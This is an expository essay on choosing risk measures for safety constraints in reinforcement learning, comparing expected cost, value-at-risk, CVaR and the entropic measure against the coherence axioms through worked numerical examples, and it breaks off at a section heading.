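# Coherent risk measures and the case against value-at-risk as a safety constraint

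## Limits on cumulative cost, and how a risk measure sets them

A *risk measure* is a rule that turns an uncertain cost into a single number. Bank regulators use risk measures to decide how much capital a bank must hold against trading losses, and engineers use them to decide whether a machine is safe enough to run. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four axioms that a sensible risk measure should satisfy, and called a measure *coherent* if it satisfies all four. Value-at-risk (VaR), for years the standard measure in banking, is not coherent, but the closely related conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is.

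The same choice comes up in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions. People who train such programs to drive cars or control robots want to limit the harm the programs cause. Harm varies from one run to the next, so they have to pick a risk measure that reduces it to a single number they can compare with the limit.

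### The expected-cost constraint

A *policy* is what the program learns: for every situation, a probability for each action available there. An *episode* is one run of the policy from start to finish, such as one car journey. At each step the designer charges a cost, perhaps 1 for every second the car spends too close to a cyclist and 0 otherwise. The *cumulative cost* C is the sum of these charges over the episode:

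C = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

Here c₀, c₁, c₂ are the costs at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Later costs count for less unless γ = 1, which makes the sum a plain total. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) study two kinds of risk limit and discount costs in only one. They leave costs undiscounted in the other because, they argue, a future threat matters as much as a present one in many engineering problems.

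C is a random variable. The policy may choose actions at random, and the surroundings vary, so two episodes under the same policy can cost very different amounts. The usual safety constraint deals with this by averaging. The designer looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

E[C] ≤ d,

where d is the *cost limit*. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this one of the most popular formulations in the field, and they trace its popularity to a convenience: expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward. A designer can therefore subtract the cost from the reward, with some penalty weight, and use standard algorithms on the result.

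Averaging has an obvious weakness. Take two policies, which will serve as the running example:

- Policy A costs 10 with probability 0.10, and 0 otherwise.
- Policy B costs 100 with probability 0.04, and 0 otherwise.

The expected cost is 1 for A and 4 for B, so both meet a limit of d = 5. But one episode in 25 under B costs 100, twenty times the limit, and B passes only because the other 24 cost nothing. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan et al., 2026) calls this "expectation myopia". A limit of 2 would admit A and reject B, but it would also reject a policy that costs exactly 4 in every episode. A designer who accepts a steady cost of 4 but not an occasional cost of 100 cannot express that preference as a limit on E[C].

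The other extreme is to require C ≤ d in every episode, with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues' survey includes this version too, but it can rule out nearly everything useful. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) remark in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. VaR and CVaR both fall between the average and the worst case.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

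A risk measure ρ assigns a number ρ(C) to the cost C, and the safety constraint becomes ρ(C) ≤ d. E[C] is one choice of ρ(C). VaR and CVaR also need a level α, which is near 1 (0.95 in every example). Since C is a cost, larger values are worse. Finance papers often use profits instead of costs, and some papers, including Majumdar and Pavone's, use α for the small tail probability that is 1−α here. Their formulas need converting before use.

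VaR is the smallest number that C stays at or below with probability at least α:

VaR(C) = min{x : P(C ≤ x) ≥ α}.

A limit on VaR is equivalent to a limit on the probability that an episode's cost C exceeds a threshold d, because VaR(C) ≤ d exactly when P(C > d) ≤ 1−α. If VaR(C) ≤ d, then P(C ≤ d) ≥ P(C ≤ VaR(C)) ≥ α, so P(C > d) ≤ 1−α. Conversely, if P(C > d) ≤ 1−α, then P(C ≤ d) ≥ α, so d is one of the values x in the definition of VaR. VaR(C) is the smallest of those values, so it cannot exceed d.

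Engineers call the probability version a *chance constraint*, and Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) note the equivalence in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*. The strict inequality in P(C > d) can change whether a policy passes. Chow and colleagues use "at least" in place of "more than" in their chance constraint. With a limit of 10, policy A has zero probability of costing more than 10 but a 0.10 probability of costing at least 10, so it passes one version and fails the other. The two versions agree when costs vary continuously, but episode costs are often whole numbers of incidents.

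CVaR is the average of C over its worst 1−α share of outcomes, so at α = 0.95 it is the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes. For a continuous distribution, this equals the expected cost given that C is at least VaR(C). When a single cost value can have positive probability, as it does for A and B, the worst 1−α share may need to include only part of that probability. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) gives a definition that allows this split.

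Policy B shows how the splitting works. Its VaR is 0, because C equals 0 with probability 0.96, which is already more than 0.95. To find the CVaR, fill up the worst 5% starting from the top. The outcome of 100 takes up four of the five percentage points, and the remaining point has to come from the outcome of 0. So

CVaR = (0.04 × 100 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.05 = 80.

Two simpler averages fail to give CVaR here. The average of the costs strictly above VaR is 100. The average of the costs at or above VaR is 4, the mean over all episodes, since every episode costs at least 0. Rockafellar and Uryasev point out that CVaR is a coherent measure, but neither of these averages is in general. In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) arrived at CVaR by averaging quantiles and showed that it is the same measure as "expected shortfall".

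Under policy A, 10% of episodes cost 10. Every episode in the worst 5% therefore costs 10, so the policy's VaR and CVaR are both 10.

| Policy | Expected cost | VaR | CVaR | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 with probability 0.10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B: 100 with probability 0.04 | 4 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

B passes a VaR limit of 5 and A fails it, but a CVaR limit of 20 reverses both results. Making B's accidents worse would not change the VaR result, either. If the 100 became a million, B's VaR would still be 0, while its CVaR would rise to 800,000.

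The CVaR limit is 20 and the VaR limit is 5 because CVaR is never smaller than VaR, so the same d is a stricter limit on CVaR. With d = 5, both policies would fail the CVaR test. For the same reason, CVaR(C) ≤ d implies the chance constraint P(C > d) ≤ 1−α. The converse is false, and policy B is a counterexample.

Raising the VaR level from 0.95 to 0.97 would catch the problem with B, because B's VaR is 0 for every α up to 0.96 and 100 for every α above that. But a policy with the same accident at probability 0.02 would still pass at 0.97, and optimising a policy against a VaR limit can push it towards such rare, large costs. CVaR does not jump like this as α changes. For B, it rises continuously from 80 at α = 0.95 to 100 at α = 0.96 and stays there.

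A better defence of VaR is that sometimes only the probability of failure matters. Chow and colleagues recommend VaR where there is a well-defined failure state, such as a robot colliding with an obstacle, and Majumdar and Pavone accept chance constraints for yes-or-no events. Chemingui and colleagues build the idea into their method by clipping the cumulative cost at the limit, so that every episode over the limit counts as equally catastrophic. With a limit of 5, clipping would make A look worse than B, since A exceeds the limit in 10% of episodes and B in 4%. If costs of 10 and 100 both mean that the robot is destroyed, B is the safer policy and VaR ranks the two correctly. If they measure amounts of harm, B's accidents are ten times as bad as A's, and a safety constraint should take that into account.

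### The minimisation formula

CVaR would be awkward to use if computing it always meant finding VaR first and then splitting lumps of probability. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way around this:

CVaR(C) = min over t of { t + E[(C − t)⁺] / (1−α) },

where (C − t)⁺ is the amount by which C exceeds t, or 0 if it does not. They proved it first for continuous distributions, and their 2002 paper extended it to all distributions with a finite mean.

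The variable t can be thought of as a reserve set aside before the episode starts. Each unit of reserve adds 1 to the total, and each unit of cost beyond the reserve adds 1/(1−α), which is 20 at α = 0.95. The formula picks the reserve that minimizes the expected total. Another unit of reserve adds 1 and removes 20 × P(C > t) on average, so raising the reserve lowers the expected total as long as the probability of exceeding it is above 0.05. The reserve at which that stops being true is VaR, and the expected total there is CVaR.

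For policy B, each extra unit of reserve adds 1 to the bill and saves only 20 × 0.04 = 0.8, so the best reserve is 0 and the bill is 20 × 4 = 80. For policy A, each extra unit saves 20 × 0.10 = 2 until the reserve reaches 10, and nothing after that, so the best reserve is 10 and the bill is 10. Both answers agree with the table, and neither calculation involves splitting anything.

The safety constraint CVaR(C) ≤ d holds exactly when at least one value of t makes the expression in braces at most d. A training algorithm can therefore search for the policy and t at the same time, and it can estimate the expectation by averaging over sampled episodes. Chow and colleagues do this with an algorithm that adjusts the policy and t to reduce the expected cost of the task plus a penalty for exceeding the CVaR limit. The algorithm raises the penalty weight while the policy is over the limit. They prove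 that the procedure converges, and they test it on an optimal stopping problem and on choosing which advertisements to show.

The same formula gives a weaker guarantee for policies than for investment portfolios. In a portfolio problem where the loss is convex in the decision, the whole minimisation is convex, so any local minimum is global. Rockafellar and Uryasev state that this result requires the probabilities of the underlying events not to depend on the decision. An investor's choice of shares usually meets this condition, but a policy usually does not, because its actions change which situations arise later in the episode. Chow and colleagues therefore claim convergence only to locally optimal policies.

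### The four axioms and the deposit

Let C and C′ be two random costs. A risk measure ρ is coherent if it satisfies:

- Monotonicity: if C ≤ C′ in every outcome, then ρ(C) ≤ ρ(C′).
- Translation invariance: ρ(C + k) = ρ(C) + k for any fixed amount k.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λC) = λρ(C) for any number λ ≥ 0.
- Subadditivity: ρ(C + C′) ≤ ρ(C) + ρ(C′).

CVaR satisfies all four axioms for any distribution with a finite mean. VaR satisfies the first three but not subadditivity. Specialists sometimes overlook this, as Chemingui and colleagues do when they list VaR among the coherent measures in their introduction.

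Artzner and colleagues framed the axioms for capital requirements, where a regulator or an exchange wants to know how much capital a bank or trader should put up before a position that might lose money is acceptable. Their paper examined rules then in use, including those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and quantile-based methods such as VaR. In this setting ρ(C) is the amount of capital the holder must put up, and each axiom is a claim about how that amount should behave. The argument had practical consequences, such as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's 2014 decision, cited by Majumdar and Pavone, to replace VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

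Majumdar and Pavone apply the axioms to robots by imagining a Robot Certification Agency that decides whether a robot may operate. The owner must first deposit enough money, ρ(C), to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover whatever costs the robot incurs, such as repairs after an accident. For policy B, an agency indifferent to risk would ask for the expected cost, 4, and a very cautious one would ask for the worst case, 100. An agency that used CVaR would ask for 80. An agency that used VaR would ask for nothing, though it would require a deposit of 10 for policy A. Majumdar and Pavone argue that any sensible agency would respect the four axioms and two more, also from the finance literature: costs with the same distribution require the same deposit, and combining costs that always rise and fall together does not reduce the total deposit.

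The story depends on the premise that costs are in monetary terms, which Majumdar and Pavone number A0 and state before the axioms. They contrast such costs with the abstract penalties that control engineers commonly use, such as the squared distance of a machine from its target. To set a deposit, the agency needs a unit in which it can add up different harms and offset the total with money.

Costs in reinforcement learning often lack such a unit. Many of the formulations that Wachi and colleagues survey use a per-step cost scaled between 0 and 1, and one counts visits to unsafe states. If a designer assigns a cost of 1 to a scraped bumper and 1 to an injured pedestrian, the sum treats the two events as interchangeable. No choice of ρ can change that, even though the sum is a valid random variable whose CVaR is easy to compute. The unit need not be money, but it must be common to all the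 harms in the sum, and a cost of 100 must be ten times as bad as a cost of 10. If either condition fails, a designer can still impose the axioms as mathematical conditions, but interpreting risk as a deposit no longer gives a reason to want them.

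## Monotonicity, translation invariance and positive homogeneity

VaR satisfies all three axioms. If C never exceeds C′, then C stays at or below any given number at least as often as C′ does, so the VaR of C cannot exceed that of C′. Adding 5 to every outcome raises VaR by 5, and doubling every outcome doubles it. The case against VaR must therefore rest on subadditivity or on arguments from outside the axioms. These three axioms still matter for a safety constraint because they rule out some popular alternatives to VaR and CVaR, and because they determine whether a designer can check a limit against a rough cost model, update it halfway through an episode, or restate it in another unit.

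### Monotonicity

Monotonicity requires that if C ≤ C′ in every outcome, then ρ(C) ≤ ρ(C′). An outcome includes everything random in an episode, such as the weather, the other traffic and the policy's own random choices. Majumdar and Pavone illustrate the axiom with two cars, one of which costs less than the other in both sunshine and rain. An agency that demanded a larger deposit for the cheaper car would be wrong, whatever its attitude to risk.

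Monotonicity is useful because designers rarely know the true cost. Suppose a car's sensors cannot measure the distance to a cyclist exactly, so the designer assigns a cost whenever the cyclist might be too close. If the assigned total Ĉ is at least the true total C in every episode, monotonicity gives ρ(C) ≤ ρ(Ĉ), so any policy that keeps ρ(Ĉ) within the limit also keeps ρ(C) within it. This guarantee requires Ĉ to be at least C in every episode, not just on average. If a cost model overestimates on average but underestimates in the worst 5% of episodes, a policy could meet the limit under the model while its true CVaR is far over it.

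Comparing two policies outcome by outcome is awkward, since they take the car into different traffic. If ρ is monotone and *law-invariant*, meaning that it depends only on the probability distribution of the cost, then ρ(C) ≤ ρ(C′) whenever C is no more likely than C′ to exceed any given threshold. This follows because one can rank the episodes under each policy from worst to best and pair those of equal rank, and C ≤ C′ within every pair.

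Even so, monotonicity alone determines few rankings. In the running example, policy A is more likely than policy B to exceed any threshold between 0 and 10, while B is more likely to exceed any threshold between 10 and 100. A monotone measure can therefore rank them either way, and VaR and CVaR rank them in opposite orders. The axiom also allows ρ to stay the same when an outcome gets worse, as VaR does when B's accident goes from 100 to a million.

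The best-known measure that breaks monotonicity is the expected cost plus a multiple of the variance, which Majumdar and Pavone describe as very popular in robotics. Their counterexample has two controllers and four equally likely disturbances:

| Controller | Costs in the four outcomes | Mean | Variance | Mean plus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never dearer | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
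| Never cheaper | 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2.75 | 0.6875 | 3.4375 |

With a limit of 3.5, the constraint rejects one controller and admits the other, even though the rejected controller's cost is never higher. Raising the lowest cost from 1 to 2 adds 0.25 to the mean, but it reduces the variance by 0.5625 because that outcome is now closer to the others.

When a risk score is the mean cost plus b times the variance, a small increase in the cost of one outcome lowers the score whenever that outcome's cost is more than 1/(2b) below the mean. With b = 1, the threshold is half a unit below the mean. This is a bigger problem for a learned policy than for a fixed pair of controllers, because a training algorithm searches for changes that lower the measured risk. Under a constraint on this score, the policy could learn to cause more harm in its good episodes, because bringing their costs closer to those of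 its bad episodes reduces the variance.

Adding the standard deviation to the mean, instead of the variance, still violates monotonicity. A policy that costs exactly 1 in every episode scores 1. A policy that costs 1 with probability 0.96 and nothing otherwise scores 0.96 + 0.20 = 1.16, although it never costs more than the first.

A defender of the variance could argue that predictability has value in itself. A fleet operator may prefer costs between 2 and 4 to costs between 1 and 4, because the narrower range is easier to plan for. That may well be true, but then unpredictability is a further harm, and the designer can include it in C or limit it separately. Building it into ρ lets a policy meet the safety limit by doing damage, which seems a decisive reason against doing so here.

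### Translation invariance

For any fixed amount k, ρ(C + k) = ρ(C) + k. If a robot's owner must pay a fixed charge on top of the random costs, the deposit rises by the same amount.

In a safety constraint, the fixed amount is usually cost that the policy has already incurred. Suppose the limit is 10, costs are undiscounted, and the car has incurred a cost of 3 so far. Let C′ be the cost still to come. Then ρ(3 + C′) ≤ 10 exactly when ρ(C′) ≤ 7, so past cost is simply subtracted from the limit. A training algorithm can track the remaining limit as a single number, and some algorithms include it in the state the policy acts on.

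Root-mean-square cost, √E[C²], gives extra weight to large costs but violates translation invariance. Suppose the car has already incurred a cost of 5 and follows policy A for the rest of the episode, adding a cost of 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The root-mean-square of the total cost is √(0.9 × 5² + 0.1 × 15²) ≈ 6.7, which is within a limit of 7. But the root-mean-square of the remaining cost is √(0.1 × 10²) ≈ 3.2, which exceeds the remaining budget of 2. The same policy passes or fails depending on whether the designer adds past cost to the total or subtracts it from the limit.

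Mean-plus-variance is translation invariant, because adding a constant k to every outcome raises the mean by k and leaves the variance unchanged. Majumdar and Pavone mistakenly list translation invariance among the axioms it breaks.

Together with monotonicity, translation invariance also limits how much errors in the cost model can change the measured risk. If C and C′ never differ by more than ε, then C ≤ C′ + ε, so ρ(C) ≤ ρ(C′) + ε, and the same holds with C and C′ exchanged. This helps when a simulation stops before the episode does. With costs between 0 and 1 at each step and γ = 0.99, everything after step 500 can add at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰/0.01, or about 0.66, to the total. Adding 0.66 to the risk measured on the first 500 steps therefore gives an upper bound on the risk of the full episode. Without this addition, the check could underestimate the risk, because the omitted steps can only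 increase the total.

Algorithms that work backwards through an episode also rely on monotonicity and translation invariance. They repeatedly apply a *Bellman operator*, which updates an estimate of the future cost from every situation by looking one step further ahead. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) study operators that contain a risk measure, for problems where the designer is unsure of the transition probabilities. They prove that, under the two axioms, every update multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If two estimates v and w differ by at most ε in every situation, then v ≤ w + ε, so the update of v is at most the update of w + ε, which equals the update of w plus γε. With γ below 1, repeated updating therefore converges to one answer, but the two axioms do not guarantee that this answer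 is the risk of the whole discounted total.

One objection to translation invariance is that it fails when it compares amounts in the money of different dates. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, point out that a deposit can earn interest. At an interest rate r, an extra certain cost of (1 + r)k at the end of the period therefore requires only k more at the start. They fix this by converting everything to present value first. A discounted cumulative cost is already in present value, so a certain cost of k at step h adds γʰk to both C and ρ(C). But d is then also in present-value units, and a designer who thinks of it as a number of incidents will misread it.

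A second worry is that translation invariance gives the same remaining cost the same risk whatever has happened before, while somebody who has nearly exhausted a budget might reasonably become more cautious. The budget constraint can supply this caution without any change to ρ, because it compares the remaining risk with the remaining budget. A policy whose remaining risk is 5 passes when 7 is left in the budget but fails when only 1 is left.

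### Acceptance sets

Translation invariance lets a designer restate any limit as a limit of zero, because ρ(C) ≤ d means the same as ρ(C − d) ≤ 0. The overrun C − d is negative when an episode stays under the limit. The *acceptance set* of ρ consists of all random costs whose risk is at most 0, so a policy meets the limit when its overrun is in the set. For expected cost, the set contains every random cost with a mean of at most 0. For VaR at α = 0.95, it contains every random cost that is positive with probability at most 0.05. For the worst case, it contains only costs that are never positive.

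Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, use the fact that the set of acceptable costs determines the risk measure. ρ(C) is the smallest m for which C − m is acceptable, since ρ(C − m) ≤ 0 means ρ(C) ≤ m. A designer can therefore first decide which overruns are tolerable and then derive ρ from that decision. Majumdar and Pavone's deposit is likewise the smallest amount that, when subtracted from the costs, leaves a risk of zero.

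Each of the other axioms then becomes a property of the acceptance set. Monotonicity means that if a random cost is acceptable, so is any cost that never exceeds it. Positive homogeneity means that an acceptable cost stays acceptable when multiplied by any positive number, so the set is a cone. If the set is convex, averaging two acceptable costs outcome by outcome gives another acceptable cost. Föllmer and Weber note that a monotone, translation-invariant measure is coherent exactly when its acceptance set is a convex cone. They consider the cone condition questionable, and positive homogeneity is the most disputed of the three axioms in this section.

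### Positive homogeneity

Positive homogeneity requires that ρ(λC) = λρ(C) for any λ ≥ 0. Majumdar and Pavone defend this as a change of units, because a deposit expressed in cents should be a hundred times the number in dollars.

Mean-plus-variance also violates positive homogeneity, so changing the units of cost can reverse a ranking. Policy A costs 10 with probability 0.10 and 0 otherwise, and policy B costs exactly 4 in every episode. Policy A has mean 1 and variance 9, so it scores 10 and ranks as riskier than policy B, which scores 4. If the same costs are measured in units of ten, policy A scores 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 and policy B scores 0.4, so policy A ranks as safer even though the harm is unchanged.

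The argument from units is weaker than it seems, though, because a designer who changes the unit must convert d anyway and could convert the weight on the variance at the same time. Multiplying that weight by 10 gives policy A a score of 0.1 + 10 × 0.09 = 1 in units of ten, which equals the original score of 10. Positive homogeneity spares the designer this extra conversion, which is convenient in a field where people often rescale costs to lie between 0 and 1, as the survey by Wachi and colleagues showed.

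But the equation ρ(λC) = λρ(C) also applies when the unit stays fixed and every harm is λ times as large. The argument from units does not justify requiring the risk to grow exactly λ-fold in that case, so the axiom needs other support.

Discounting supplies some. Write the discounted total as c + γC′, where c is the known cost of the current step and C′ is the discounted total from the next step on. Translation invariance takes c out of the measure and positive homogeneity takes out γ:

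ρ(c + γC′) = c + γρ(C′).

The same measure, with the same α, applies to the rest of the episode from any step. Discounting makes later harm count for less but doesn't change the attitude to risk. If a car faces policy B's gamble at step h and no other harm, the CVaR is 80 measured from that step and 80γʰ measured from the start.

The remaining budget needs the same conversion. If the discounted cost up to step h is k, the remaining cost C′ must satisfy ρ(C′) ≤ (d − k)/γʰ. With γ = 0.99, one unit of unspent budget permits a risk of about 152 at step 500. A designer who finds this alarming is objecting to discounting harm itself, since a constraint on expected cost has the same property.

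Benyamine and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, asking which law-invariant measures make the step-by-step recursion give the correct risk of a discounted return in every problem of a broad class, with the same measure applied at each step. Apart from measures that give every return the same number, any such measure must be positively homogeneous. Positive homogeneity is not sufficient, because the measure must also be additive over independent quantities, and CVaR is not. Their setting again has uncertain transition probabilities, with risk measured across the possible models and an ordinary average taken within each.

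### The entropic risk measure

The *entropic risk measure* satisfies monotonicity and translation invariance but not positive homogeneity. For a risk-aversion parameter β above 0, it is

Ent(C; β) = (1/β) ln E[exp(βC)].

Föllmer and Schied derive the case β = 1 from an acceptance set. Suppose a random cost C is acceptable when E[exp(βC)] ≤ 1. The exponential grows fast enough that a few large positive costs can outweigh many negative ones. The risk of C is the smallest m for which E[exp(β(C − m))] ≤ 1, which is (1/β) log E[exp(βC)]. This measure approaches the expected cost as β shrinks towards 0 and the worst case as β grows. For small β it is roughly E[C] plus β/2 times the variance, so it behaves like mean-plus-variance for mild risks, but it is always monotone.

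For the two policies of the running example, the measure gives:

| β | Policy A (10 with probability 0.10) | Policy B (100 with probability 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 1.05 | 6.65 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 67.8 |
| 1 | 7.70 | 96.8 |
| very large | 10 | 100 |

At β = 0.1 the entropic risk measure is close to the average for policy A and much closer to the worst case for policy B. Its degree of risk aversion depends on the product βC, so β has no meaning without the scale of the costs. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) names this dependence on scale as one of two serious practical limitations. The other is that β is hard to interpret and does not correspond to the α of VaR or CVaR. Entropic value-at-risk, a coherent measure built from the entropic one, was a response to these limitations.

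A simple rule replaces positive homogeneity. Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, call it positive quasi-homogeneity, and in cost terms it is

Ent(λC; β) = λ Ent(C; λβ).

The proof is one line of algebra: multiply and divide by λ in front of the logarithm. The rule means that a designer who scales the costs down also scales the risk aversion down. For a discounted total it gives

Ent(c + γC′; β) = c + γ Ent(C′; γβ),

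and after h steps the parameter has fallen from β to βγʰ. Risk aversion fades as the episode goes on. Suppose again that γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1, and that the car faces policy B's gamble at a single step, with no other cost. In the units of that step, the risk is:

| Step of the gamble | Risk aversion βγʰ | Entropic risk | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 67.8 | 80 |
| 100 | 0.037 | 25.2 | 80 |
| 500 | 0.0007 | 4.1 | 80 |

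By step 500 the entropic measure nearly equals the expected cost of 4. Viewed from the start of the episode, both risks also shrink by the factor γʰ. The late gamble therefore loses weight under CVaR only through this factor, while under the entropic measure it also loses weight because the measure approaches the expected cost.

Hau and colleagues show that, because risk aversion fades with each step, discounted problems with no fixed end do not in general have an optimal policy that depends only on the current situation. The policy must also depend on the time step. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses the same recursion in a planning algorithm, with risk aversion βγʰ at step h.

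Whether this fading is a fault depends on why the designer discounts. If a harm at step 500 really matters less than one at step 0, its contribution to C should be small, and the entropic measure is meant to be nearly risk-neutral about small harms. But people often choose γ to make algorithms converge, and then the policy becomes nearly risk-neutral late in the episode even though nobody intended it.

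One way to stop the fading is to apply the same β at every step. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) studies an objective of this kind. In cost form it is

c₀ + γ Ent(c₁ + γ Ent(c₂ + …; β); β).

Policy B's gamble now has a risk of 67.8 in the units of its own step, regardless of when it occurs. But the value the recursion gives at the start is no longer the entropic risk of C. By the scaling rule, γ Ent(X; β) equals Ent(γX; β/γ), so in present-value terms the recursion applies a risk aversion that grows with the step h as β/γʰ. A designer who adopts the recursion is therefore limiting a different quantity and needs to choose the limit d again.

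Setting γ = 1 avoids the problem, because later rewards are no longer scaled down. Su and colleagues study undiscounted total rewards in problems where every policy eventually reaches an end state. They show that the entropic measure then has an optimal policy that doesn't depend on the time step, provided the optimal value is finite.

A common justification for discounting, that γ stands for the probability that the episode continues, works for expected cost but not for CVaR or entropic risk. Take a policy that costs 1 at every step. With γ = 0.99, its discounted total is exactly 100, so its CVaR is 100. If the costs are undiscounted and the episode continues after each step with probability 0.99, the total still averages 100 but varies with the episode's length, and its CVaR at α = 0.95 is about 398. Its entropic risk is infinite for every β above roughly 0.01. Positive homogeneity keeps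 the discount factor from changing the attitude to risk, but it cannot restore the risk that a designer removes by replacing a random ending with a discount.

Despite these difficulties, people use the entropic measure, mainly because it can be computed step by step. If one computes the entropic risk at each situation that can arise tomorrow, and then the entropic risk of those numbers, the result is the entropic risk of the whole. Hau and colleagues note that the only other law-invariant convex risk measures with this consistency over time are the expected cost and the worst case, which are the two limits of the entropic family. VaR and CVaR both lack it.

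### Harm that grows out of proportion

The main objection to positive homogeneity is that ten times the harm may be more than ten times as bad. A hospital can treat ten injured people in one evening, but a hundred might overwhelm it. Föllmer and Schied give liquidity as an example from finance. A trader can sell a small holding at the market price, but selling a very large one pushes the price down. *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage* (2022) cites evidence that people become more averse to risk when losses are large.

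That paper also has an argument specific to portfolios. An investor who finds a position with negative risk and a positive expected return can keep doubling it. Under a positively homogeneous measure, each doubling makes the risk more negative, so the risk limit never stops the investor. A regulator using such a measure cannot be sure in advance of excluding these opportunities, unless the measure is the worst case. The paper concludes that regulators should look beyond positively homogeneous measures when they constrain portfolios.

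This argument carries over to policies only in part. If costs are never negative and the limit is fixed, multiplying the harm eventually breaks the limit under any coherent measure that gives the policy a positive risk. But this no longer holds if the limit grows in proportion to the harm. Suppose a regulator allows a certain risk per car, and a software defect affects every car in the fleet on the same day, so that the total cost for n cars is nC, where C is the cost for one. Under a coherent measure, ρ(nC) = nρ(C), so a regulator who approves one car must approve a million. The calculation ignores that a million simultaneous accidents are more than a million times as bad as one.

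Föllmer and Schied respond by weakening the axioms. A *convex risk measure* is monotone and translation invariant, and in place of positive homogeneity and subadditivity it satisfies

ρ(λC + (1 − λ)C′) ≤ λρ(C) + (1 − λ)ρ(C′) for λ between 0 and 1.

Every coherent measure is convex in this sense, but not every convex measure is coherent, and the entropic measure is an example. If ρ(0) = 0, convexity implies that risk grows at least in proportion to scale. For a fleet of n cars, C is the weighted average of nC, with weight 1/n, and a cost of zero, with weight 1 − 1/n. Convexity then gives ρ(C) ≤ ρ(nC)/n, so the risk of n cars is at least n times the risk of one.

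Entropic risk can grow much faster than the cost of an accident. With β = 0.1, an accident that costs 10 with probability 0.04 has an entropic risk of 0.66. Raising the cost tenfold to 100, which gives policy B, raises the risk about a hundredfold to 67.8.

Föllmer and Schied's representation theorem explains where the extra growth comes from. When there are finitely many outcomes, every convex risk measure has the form

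ρ(C) = max over Q of { E_Q[C] − penalty(Q) },

where Q ranges over alternative probabilities for the outcomes and E_Q is the expected cost under them. For the entropic measure, the penalty is the relative entropy of Q, a standard measure of how far Q departs from the original probabilities, divided by β. Multiplying the costs raises the first term and leaves the penalty as it was, so a more pessimistic Q becomes worth its penalty. In the example, the maximising Q gives the accident a probability of 0.10 when it costs 10 and 0.999 when it costs 100. A coherent measure corresponds to a penalty that is either zero or infinite, and scaling the costs then has no effect on which Q attains the maximum. CVaR at α = 0.95 gives the accident a probability of 0.8 in both cases.

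Giving up positive homogeneity has another drawback besides the fading and the unit-bearing parameter. Föllmer and Weber observe that convexity and subadditivity together imply positive homogeneity when ρ(0) = 0, so a convex measure that gives up positive homogeneity must also give up subadditivity. At β = 0.1, policy A has an entropic risk of 1.59, but two copies of A whose accidents always coincide have a risk of 4.94, more than twice as much. That may be the right answer for harms that compound. But without subadditivity, a designer cannot split a limit between two subsystems, check each against its own share, and conclude that the whole is safe.

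The other response is to keep the axiom and put the disproportion into the costs. If an injury is a thousand times as bad as a scrape, the designer assigns it a thousand times the cost. The deposit interpretation already required a severity scale of this kind. On such a scale, positive homogeneity is hard to object to, because C already includes anything that makes a large harm disproportionately bad.

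This response requires numbers that nobody may have. Majumdar and Pavone warn that reshaping costs to make an ordinary average look risk-averse can turn into "cost function hacking", and that a careless choice can make a robot behave irrationally. Here the roles are more clearly separated, since the costs record how bad each harm is and ρ deals with how likely it is. But a designer who raises the cost of a rare accident because the policy looks reckless is again reshaping costs to produce caution, and an outsider would find this difficult to detect.

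The two responses are closer than they look. Since the exponential is an increasing function, Ent(C; β) ≤ d holds exactly when

E[exp(βC)] ≤ exp(βd).

An entropic constraint is therefore an ordinary expected-cost constraint on an exponential severity scale. With β = 0.1 and severity measured relative to a zero-cost episode, an episode that costs 100 is about 12,800 times as bad as one that costs 10. Anyone who sets β has accepted a ratio like this, probably without calculating it. A designer who wants severity to grow with cost in some other way has to specify how, either in the costs or in the acceptance set of a different convex measure.

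A fixed charge per step cannot express harms that become disproportionate only as they accumulate, such as a worker's exposure to radiation over a shift. If costs are undiscounted, the designer can instead charge each step for the increase in the severity of the running total. These increases add up to the severity of the whole episode, and all three axioms apply to the result. The policy then has to observe the running total, because the same small exposure adds more severity late in the shift than early in it.

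## Subadditivity, and why value-at-risk fails it

Subadditivity, ρ(C + C′) ≤ ρ(C) + ρ(C′), is the axiom that VaR fails. *Seven Proofs for the Subadditivity of Expected Shortfall* (Embrechts and Wang, 2015) calls it the key property that distinguishes VaR from CVaR.

For a positively homogeneous measure, subadditivity and convexity are the same condition. Subadditivity gives ρ(λC + (1−λ)C′) ≤ ρ(λC) + ρ((1−λ)C′), and positive homogeneity turns the right-hand side into λρ(C) + (1−λ)ρ(C′), which is convexity. Conversely, C + C′ is twice the average of C and C′, so convexity gives ρ(C + C′) = 2ρ(½C + ½C′) ≤ ρ(C) + ρ(C′). VaR is positively homogeneous, so it is not a convex risk measure either. (Averaging here means taking half of each cost in the same episode. Tossing a coin to decide which of two policies to run is a different operation.)

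### Limits that add up

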